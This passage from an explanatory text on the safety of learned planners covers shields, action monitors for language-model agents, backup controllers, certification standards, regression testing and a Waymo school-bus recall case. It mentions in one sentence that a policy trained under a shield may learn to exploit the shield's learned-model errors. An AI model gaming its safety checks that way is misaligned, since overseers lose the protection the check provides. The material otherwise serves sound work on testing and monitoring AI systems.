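If engineers set the shield before the job starts, it permits two full trips. On the third trip, it stops the policy from loading a second package, so the last two packages travel separately and the job takes four trips instead of three.

The shield has to track the cumulative risk from the start of the job. After two trips without a drop, a third full trip has a 4% risk, which seems well within the limit. A shield that compared only the next trip's risk with the limit would never block anything, and the risk of a drop over ten full trips would be about 34%.

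The 0.04 might be an estimate from 20 drops in 500 recorded trips. With so few records, the true probability could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 6%. Two full trips stay within the limit only if it is at most about 5.1%. If it is 6%, two full trips carry a risk of 11.6%, and the shield would still permit them. If it is 2.5%, the depot could safely make four full trips, so the shield would be slowing it down unnecessarily. A cautious engineer would assume 6% and permit only one full trip.

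The drops may not be independent either. Suppose a fifth of days are icy, and 16% of full trips on those days drop a package, compared with 1% on other days. The average is still 4%, but two full trips on an icy day carry a 29% risk of at least one drop. The shield would need to take the weather into account.

If a shield uses probabilities from a learned model, the model's errors carry over to the shield, and a policy trained with the shield may learn to exploit them, much as a planner does. Marzari and colleagues observe that researchers have mainly demonstrated shields on small tasks with a limited number of distinct states. They also point out that engineers have to verify any safety limits that are learned.

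### Checking whether each action worked

*Execution monitoring* compares each action's expected effects with its actual effects. For example, the Remote Agent's executive checked that its commands had taken effect and requested a new plan if a repair failed.

At the depot, the domain model already lists each action's expected effects. After the truck loads package A into slot 1, A should be in slot 1. If the observed state is different, the next step depends on which facts the rest of the plan needs. A program can find these facts by working backwards from the goal through the remaining actions, removing the facts each action will make true and adding its preconditions.

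Suppose the remaining plan is to drive to the customer and unload A from slot 1. It needs the truck to be at the depot and A to be in slot 1. There are three possible responses:

- Continue if the difference doesn't matter, for example because someone has put an extra parcel in slot 2.
- Repair the plan if A is still on the floor, by loading it again.
- Stop if A has fallen and broken, because no plan can now reach the goal.

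Language-model planners usually have no domain model to supply the expected effects. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) had the language model predict the observation that would follow each action. The model proposed up to five actions at a time, and a separate check compared each prediction with the actual observation. After a mismatch, the program discarded the remaining actions and prompted the model for new ones.

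They compared this with asking the model for one action at a time and with carrying out each batch without checking. The tests used household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks with camera images (EB-Habitat). Each cell gives the average score out of 100, followed by the price-weighted amount of text processed, relative to asking for one action at a time:

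| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.8 (1.00) | 89.4 (1.00) | 66.9 (1.00) |
| Batches without checks | 83.6 (0.57) | 82.6 (0.41) | 56.6 (0.38) |
| Batches with checks | 88.6 (0.65) | 88.9 (0.69) | 67.8 (0.71) |

The checks recovered almost all of the performance lost by batching actions, and batching with checks still cost 29% to 35% less than asking for one action at a time. In one science task, the model tried to put a cup into a closed oven. Without checks, it then switched on the empty oven and waited, but with them it stopped after the failed move and opened the oven.

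The check was much less reliable on images than on text. In a sample of 300 outcomes from each benchmark, it missed no mismatches on the text tasks, and about 3.5% of its alarms on ScienceWorld were false. On EB-Habitat, the published figures imply that it missed 30 of the 232 mismatches (13%) and raised false alarms on 24 of the 68 outcomes that matched (35%).

These errors did little harm because a false alarm only triggers another call to the model, and a later check can catch a mismatch that an earlier one missed. They would matter more if a mistake couldn't be undone. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the check happens after the action and can't reverse it. An action can also pass the check because it had the expected effect, yet still be part of a bad strategy.

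### Checking before each action

Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, turn a recurring computer task, such as filing an expense report, into a program that uses neural networks to find buttons and recognise what is on the screen. Before the program takes any action that changes something, such as a click or a file edit, a language model that can read images judges whether the action should run now. For example, the model should block a click on an email field if a cookie banner is covering the page.

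The checking model answers yes or no, and the program uses the probabilities of the two answers:

p = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

It blocks the action if p reaches a threshold, which was 0.78 in the tests. A lower threshold would stop more bad actions but also more good ones. After a block, the system can hand the task to a more general agent or ask a person.

To measure wrong blocks, Suh and colleagues ran policies known to be correct. To measure missed failures, they started those policies in unexpected situations, which produced 24 actions that the check should have blocked:

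| Checking model | Correct runs with a wrong block | Bad actions allowed | Median delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 | 1.5 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0% | 6 of 24 | 1.6 seconds |

Neither model is dependable enough to be the only protection. The first allowed most of the bad actions, and the second interrupted up to a quarter of the correct runs. The results may also be slightly too favorable, because the checking models' instructions included rules that Suh and colleagues had added after earlier misses in such situations.

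One error rate is measured per run and the other per action. A run includes several actions that could each be wrongly blocked, so even a low error rate per action can interrupt many long runs.

Suh and colleagues consider blocking a correct action worse than missing a failure, because users expect a routine task to run without interruption. This is reasonable for clicks that are easy to repeat, and they assume that separate safeguards protect irreversible steps such as payments. For a truck approaching a pedestrian, missing a failure would be worse than stopping unnecessarily.

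### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can also look for signs that the current situation is unlike those the policy was trained on. A simple detector measures the distance between the current state and the most similar state in the training data, and raises an alarm if that distance is too large. Other detectors use several trained networks and raise an alarm when their outputs differ widely. If a policy was trained on deliveries of four packages, a delivery of forty should trigger an alarm.

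When unfamiliar states are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one state in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of familiar states. Out of 100,000 states, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. In their survey of robots that handle objects, Kim and colleagues list uncertainty-triggered interventions among the field's immature methods.

A familiar input can also lead to a bad decision. If the policy's input doesn't include weight, two packages that overload the truck look the same as two light ones. The policy may also have learned the wrong action for a common state. The altered formulas that NeuroSAT got wrong were almost identical to ordinary ones. A truck in a new colour, however, may produce an unfamiliar camera image without changing the right decision.

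*Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot that misses an object it is trying to grasp. The policy proposed much the same movements when run again, and a second model predicted their results accurately, so neither the policy's consistency nor the model's prediction error gave a warning. The researchers trained a network to estimate whether the policy could still complete the task after the proposed movements. The robot carried out only as many movements as this estimate supported before looking again.

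With a policy that proposes 50 movements at a time, this method succeeded on 94.3% of simulated tasks and called the policy 12.3 times per task. Looking again after every five movements succeeded on 92.1% with 34.6 calls, and carrying out all 50 before looking again succeeded on 76.1% with 4.4 calls. An existing method that relies on the policy's internal signals succeeded on 94.1% with 10.6 calls, so estimating success directly brought little or no improvement over it here.

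### How much proof does a backup save?

A backup lets engineers replace one demanding claim with two easier ones, as with the emergency diversion system. To show that the depot's truck crashes on at most one trip in 100,000, they could show that it needs rescuing on at most one trip in 1,000 and that at most one rescue in 100 fails. Showing each at 95% confidence takes about 3,300 trials in total without a failure, instead of 300,000, though the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%.

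Hobbs and colleagues write that proving the backup controller safe doesn't become harder as the main controller grows more complex. The approach can therefore be used with a main controller that is too large to prove safe.

The saving depends on testing the backup in situations like those in which it will have to take over. A backup that always stops a truck travelling straight on a dry road may fail if the network hands over control during a skid. Normal service provides little evidence that the backup works, because it rarely runs, so engineers have to create these situations deliberately.

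The monitor must also detect the danger. If it gets its distances from the same camera as the network, fog could cause errors in both, and the truck would crash without the monitor switching to the backup. Some situations are unrecoverable even with a perfect monitor. The backup's action can also be dangerous, since a truck that stops suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind.

False alarms cause delays even when the backup is safe. If the monitor wrongly stops the truck on one trip in ten, and each stop takes 20 minutes to resolve, the average trip takes two minutes longer. Operators may then widen the limits or switch the monitor off, which would weaken or remove the protection. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend run-time protection in addition to some confidence in the main controller, not instead of it.

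## What do standards require, and what must be rechecked after a change?

Regulators of aircraft software consider how engineers developed it as well as its test results, because no realistic number of tests could demonstrate the failure rates they require. Developers usually show that their process is acceptable by following DO-178C, a standard that the US aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011.

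### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C gives each program a level based on the worst result of a failure, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more checks, and someone other than the author must carry out more of them.

For the depot's truck, the process would look like this:

1. Engineers write a high-level requirement: the truck never carries more than two packages.
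2. They turn it into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. For example, the program must refuse to load a package if both slots are occupied.
3. A programmer writes the code, and a reviewer links each part of it to a low-level requirement.
4. Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests ran.

Checking these links in both directions reveals required functions that are missing from the code, as well as code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

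At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the code loads a package if the truck is at the depot *and* a package is waiting *and* a slot is free. Four tests are enough, one where all three conditions are true and three where exactly one is false. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of the second "and", the test where only the slot condition is false would expose the mistake, because the code would load the package anyway.

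Steps 2 and 3 are not meaningful for a trained network. No low-level requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37 rather than 0.41, and a reviewer can't tell whether that weight contributes to behavior nobody asked for. The coverage measurement in step 4 is also uninformative, because a single test runs all of a network's code.

DO-178C has rules for data that change a program's behaviour, such as a table of weight limits. Engineers specify which values are allowed and check the table against them. This works for a weight limit because someone knows the right number. It isn't enough for a neural network, because every parameter could be within its allowed range and the policy could still load too many packages.

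Other parts of the process still apply. Engineers can test a network against high-level requirements, and they can use ordinary methods to develop the program that does its multiplications and additions. That program takes almost the same time for every input, so they can show that it meets a deadline more easily than they could for a search.

How much of the process still applies also depends on which part is learned. If a language model writes the depot's PDDL file, a reviewer can link the condition (free ?s) to the two-package limit, as with a hand-written model. If only the search guidance is learned, the two-package limit is a requirement on the domain model and the search program. The guidance needs requirements on search time and, if it matters, plan cost.

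### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a process called *learning assurance* to fill this gap. Its 2024 concept paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work together with one. Because the link between requirements and weights is missing, the process sets requirements on the data and the training instead.

**Operating conditions.** Engineers list the conditions in which the learned component must work and the range of each. For the depot, these might be 0 to 40 packages, dry or wet roads, and drives of 20 to 60 minutes. For a policy, the list must also include the states that its own mistakes lead to, such as a truck returning to three waiting packages.

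**Data.** The data must cover the operating conditions and represent them fairly. These aims can conflict, because a fair sample of deliveries contains very few on ice. Full coverage also quickly becomes impossible. Ten conditions with three ranges each have 59,049 combinations, more than 50,000 recordings can include, so engineers have to argue that the missing combinations can't occur or are similar to the recorded ones. If the policy learns by trial and error, a simulator produces the data, so engineers need evidence about the simulator.

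When training a learned component, engineers record and justify their choice of network, training algorithm and settings, including the formula that training optimises. A reviewer reading the formula for the older CARLA driving reward might have noticed that it rewarded cars for waiting at green lights. Engineers also estimate how much worse the component will perform on new data than on its training data.

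Verifying the trained model involves testing it on data not used in training and checking that small changes to the input don't cause large changes in the output. For a planner, the evidence must also include closed-loop runs, because accurate predictions didn't lead to good driving on nuPlan.

**Verification of the implementation.** Engineers usually convert a trained network to run on the aircraft's computer and must then check the converted version. Suppose the original network gives "load" a probability of 0.504 and "drive" 0.496. If the converted network rounds to two decimal places, both become 0.50, and the choice of action depends on how the program breaks ties.

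EASA has begun to turn this approach into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal covers systems trained on data, including by supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

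Industry is writing a matching standard that sets out a process for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Its annual report, published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development.

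### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a driving planner can cause a crash even when it works as designed. PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner, might do so when another car turns.

ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards of this kind. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive. They must also argue that few unknown hazards remain.

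Engineers can estimate the remaining chance of meeting a new kind of situation by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose they sort 10,000 trips into kinds, and 20 of those kinds contain only one trip each. The chance that the next trip is of a new kind is then about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. If every kind had appeared many times, a new one would be much less likely. The estimate assumes that future trips resemble past ones, and it doesn't measure how dangerous a new kind would be.

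ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the component, the data used to train and test it, and monitoring after release.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a product is safe enough for its intended use. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or design, but it does list many topics that the argument must cover. The depot's argument might start with the claim that the truck never leaves with three packages aboard. That claim could rest on three others:

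- a shield blocks any third loading action (evidence: a proof);
- the slot sensors detect every package (evidence: trials);
- nobody loads the truck by hand (evidence: the depot's procedures).

The developer also has to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim in service. If a scale at the gate shows a third package on a truck, at least one of the three claims is wrong. A safety case is more useful than a folder of test results because it links each claim to the observation that would refute it. But the developer writes the safety case and has an incentive to look for evidence in its favour, so UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment.

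For a learned planner that drives a truck, the standards would require roughly the following evidence:

| Standard | Main concern | Evidence for the learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, if it applied | whether each piece of code does what a requirement asks | linked requirements, code and tests for everything around the network |
| Learning assurance | whether data and training support the requirements | operating conditions, data coverage, training records, tests of the converted network |
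| ISO 21448 | danger without a malfunction | known triggers such as ice or turning cars, closed-loop tests of each, an estimate of unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | errors of the AI component | limits on those errors, evidence that the data suit the task, monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 | whether the whole argument holds | a safety case covering planner, sensors, backup and operators, with measurements that could refute it |

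### Extend the old standards or replace them?

Supporters of extending the existing standards can point out that most of DO-178C covers requirements, independent review, records of every version and tests on the real computer, rather than how programmers write code. A learned component also needs all four. RTCA has already extended the standard with supplements for new techniques such as formal proof. Engineers can also develop a plan checker to the standard's highest level and apply less strict requirements to the network that proposes the plans.

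The argument for replacing DO-178C is that it relies on breaking a requirement into pieces small enough for a person to check. A network has no such pieces, and a well-kept record of its training doesn't show that it will choose the right action. On this view, adding data requirements to the old process produces more documents without supplying that evidence. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes EASA's proposal as closer to this position, since it introduces new, technology-neutral requirements instead of adapting existing regulations.

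Extending existing standards seems workable where engineers can read the learned part or where a conventional program checks its output. It is much less convincing for a large policy that controls a vehicle directly. A new standard wouldn't solve this problem either, because nobody yet has a method that could show such a policy fails less than once in a billion hours. With either approach, a regulator would still have to refuse approval, require a backup or accept a higher risk.

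### Which planners are high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act doesn't mention planners as a category. Whether a planner is *high-risk* depends on what it is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes several planning and scheduling tasks:

- dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances, or deciding which calls come first;
- acting as a safety component in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity;
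- allocating work to people on the basis of their behaviour or personal traits.

A program that assigns a depot's drivers to runs by their legal working hours is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if it used each driver's past behaviour to decide who gets the difficult routes. Predicting missed appointments does not by itself put a clinic's booking system on the high-risk list, although emergency triage is on it.

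An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. Aircraft and road vehicles are in this group, but the Act leaves their detailed requirements to aviation and vehicle law. EASA therefore presents its proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Developers of the other high-risk systems will need evidence about risks, data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and the systems must keep logs. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must also limit the risk that its biased outputs affect its future inputs, as happens with the depot planner that never selects the river road.

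These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. A 2026 amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the developer defined them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

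### A better average with new failures

Retraining is a particularly awkward change, because it can alter a policy's choice in any state. Suppose engineers retrain the depot's policy and run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 test deliveries:

| Road | Tests | Old policy passes | New policy passes | Newly fixed | Newly failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 960 | 912 | 955 | 45 | 2 |
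| icy | 40 | 38 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| total | 1,000 | 950 | 970 | 45 | 25 |

The success rate has risen from 95% to 97%. The new policy succeeds on 45 deliveries that used to fail and fails on 25 that used to succeed. If both versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But 23 of the 25 new failures are on ice.

The average improved because only 4% of the tests were on ice. The old policy succeeds 95% of the time on either kind of road, while the new one succeeds 99.5% of the time on dry roads and 37.5% on icy ones. If more than about 7% of deliveries are on ice, the new policy is worse overall. In a month when 40% of deliveries are on ice, its success rate would be about 75%.

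Engineers therefore keep a *regression suite*, a fixed set of tests that they run on every new version, and compare the results test by test. They don't have to reject a version for every new failure. They may accept a delivery that now takes 12 actions instead of 11 in exchange for 45 repairs, but not a truck with three packages aboard. It is best to decide before seeing the results which tests must never fail, because nobody is attached to the new version yet.

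Some apparent regressions are due to chance. Suppose a policy passes a test 90% of the time because the outcome partly depends on random events. If engineers run the test twice without changing anything, the policy has a 9% chance of passing the first time and failing the second. With 100 such tests, about nine would look like new failures. Engineers can avoid most of these false regressions by giving the old and new versions the same random events or by running each test many times.

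If engineers add a regression suite's failed cases to the training data, or keep retraining until every test passes, the suite no longer shows how the policy handles unfamiliar deliveries. They need fresh, randomly chosen trials to estimate the new version's failure rate.

### What old evidence still covers

Not every change invalidates everything. What engineers have to check again depends on which part they changed:

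| Changed part | Evidence that still holds | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Search guidance | every returned plan is valid in the domain model | search time, plan cost, any proof of admissibility, wrongly discarded states |
| Domain model | the search program is sound | whether the model fits the real task, stored plans, proofs that used the old model |
| Policy | the backup controller is safe from the states its proof covers | proofs about the policy, closed-loop tests, failure rates, how often the backup takes over |
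| Simulator | proofs that didn't use it | failure rates and test results from the old simulator |

To use such a table, engineers have to know exactly what changed. For ordinary software, they can store each version of the code and rebuild the program from it. For a learned component, they also need to store the data, labels, settings and simulator version. They need to store the trained weights too, because training twice on the same data can produce different networks. The starting weights are random, and computers that split up a calculation may round it differently. If someone later finds that a batch of position labels was wrong, these records show which versions were trained on it.

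### Releasing a new version in stages

Tests before release can miss a rare fault, so companies often give a new version to part of the fleet first. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 trucks and the new version causes an incident once in 1,000 truck-days. If all the trucks receive it at once, the company should expect three incidents on the first day and 90 in the first month. If only 30 trucks receive it, the expected number in the first month is 0.9, with a 41% chance of none. A small first stage limits the harm but may not reveal the fault, so the company has to keep monitoring for incidents as it expands the release.

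A company can also run the new version without letting it control anything and record where its choices differ from the old version's. This is safe and shows engineers where to look. But it is an open-loop test, so it doesn't show what would have happened after the first different choice.

Operators can also restrict where a system runs. In a 2026 recall over construction zones, the robotaxi company Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

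### When the world changes instead

A planner can become unreliable even if nobody modifies it, because roads, customers and vehicles change. Unlike a run-time monitor, which checks a single moment, *drift monitoring* checks for gradual changes over weeks or months.

Suppose the depot's safety margin for driving times is expected to be too small on 10% of drives. In a month with 200 drives, that means about 20 misses, give or take four. An engineer might set an alarm to go off at 33 misses, which would cause a false alarm in fewer than one month in 200. If the true miss rate rose to 20%, the alarm would go off in the first month about 91% of the time. If the rate rose only to 15%, that chance would be about 30%, so the depot might use a poor forecast for several months. Setting the alarm lower would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

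Both the forecast's inputs and its results need monitoring. If roadworks double the driving time on a familiar road, the inputs may look the same as before while the predictions become wrong. Monitoring only the results can reveal the problem too late, because many deliveries may already have been late by the time the alarm goes off.

Once engineers detect a change, the planner's model has to be updated. This is particularly relevant to *numeric planning*, where the model includes quantities such as fuel. Aharoni, Benyamin, Mohan and Stern presented a paper on the problem, *Adapting to Novelties in Numeric Planning*, at the 2025 ICAPS workshop on reliability.

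Suppose the model assumes each drive uses 8 litres of fuel. The 11-action plan has three drives, so it needs 24 litres, and the truck starts with 26. After the first drive, the tank contains 16 litres instead of the predicted 18. The truck may now use 10 litres on every drive, or only when loaded, or it may have taken a one-off detour.

The drive back to the depot, with an empty truck, helps to distinguish between these explanations. If it uses 10 litres, every drive probably does, and the 6 litres left won't be enough to deliver the other two packages. If it uses 8, either loaded drives use more or the first drive was unusual. The 8 litres left would be just enough for the last drive if the first was unusual, but if loaded drives use more, the last drive would need 10. A cautious planner would refuel before it.

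A program that corrects its own model in this way creates a new version that nobody has tested. Engineers could let it make changes without approval only if those changes can't lead to new unsafe plans. If a plan doesn't involve refuelling, raising the estimate of fuel use can only make the planner reject plans it used to accept. Lowering the estimate could make it accept a plan that leaves the truck stranded, so a person should approve that change first.

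### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the regulator, NHTSA.

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

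Waymo doesn't state whether the prediction method was learned, so the case isn't evidence about learned components in particular. But it shows why engineers have to retest the parts they didn't change. The feature for priority vehicles already existed and caused this behaviour only when it received different predictions. A test of the predictions alone might not have revealed the problem.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, in the first event that Waymo later traced to this fault, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then passed it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Atlanta car stopped on a side street, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students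 were getting off.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company sent the correction to all 3,067 affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The formal recall followed in December, after every car had the update.

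Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. The citations were all between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so this is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A fault this rare would barely affect an average over all driving, but would be much easier to see in a count of encounters with stopped school buses.

The August release probably doesn't explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, which suggests the earliest happened before the release.

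The incidents also continued after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district counted five violations between Waymo's letter of 5 November and the district's memo of 20 November. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that can't explain the violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district had already provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars in early December.

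The district asked Waymo to stop operating when students travel. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, out of more than 7,000 by all vehicles. A police official for the district told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those who received one violation notice did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo's record with that figure is somewhat unfair to the company, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver. But the cars share their software, so a single violation could, in principle, lead to a correction for all of them.

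The incident on 12 January had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, but testing the driving software alone would not have covered the assistant's mistake.

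On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, as one did on 22 September 2025.
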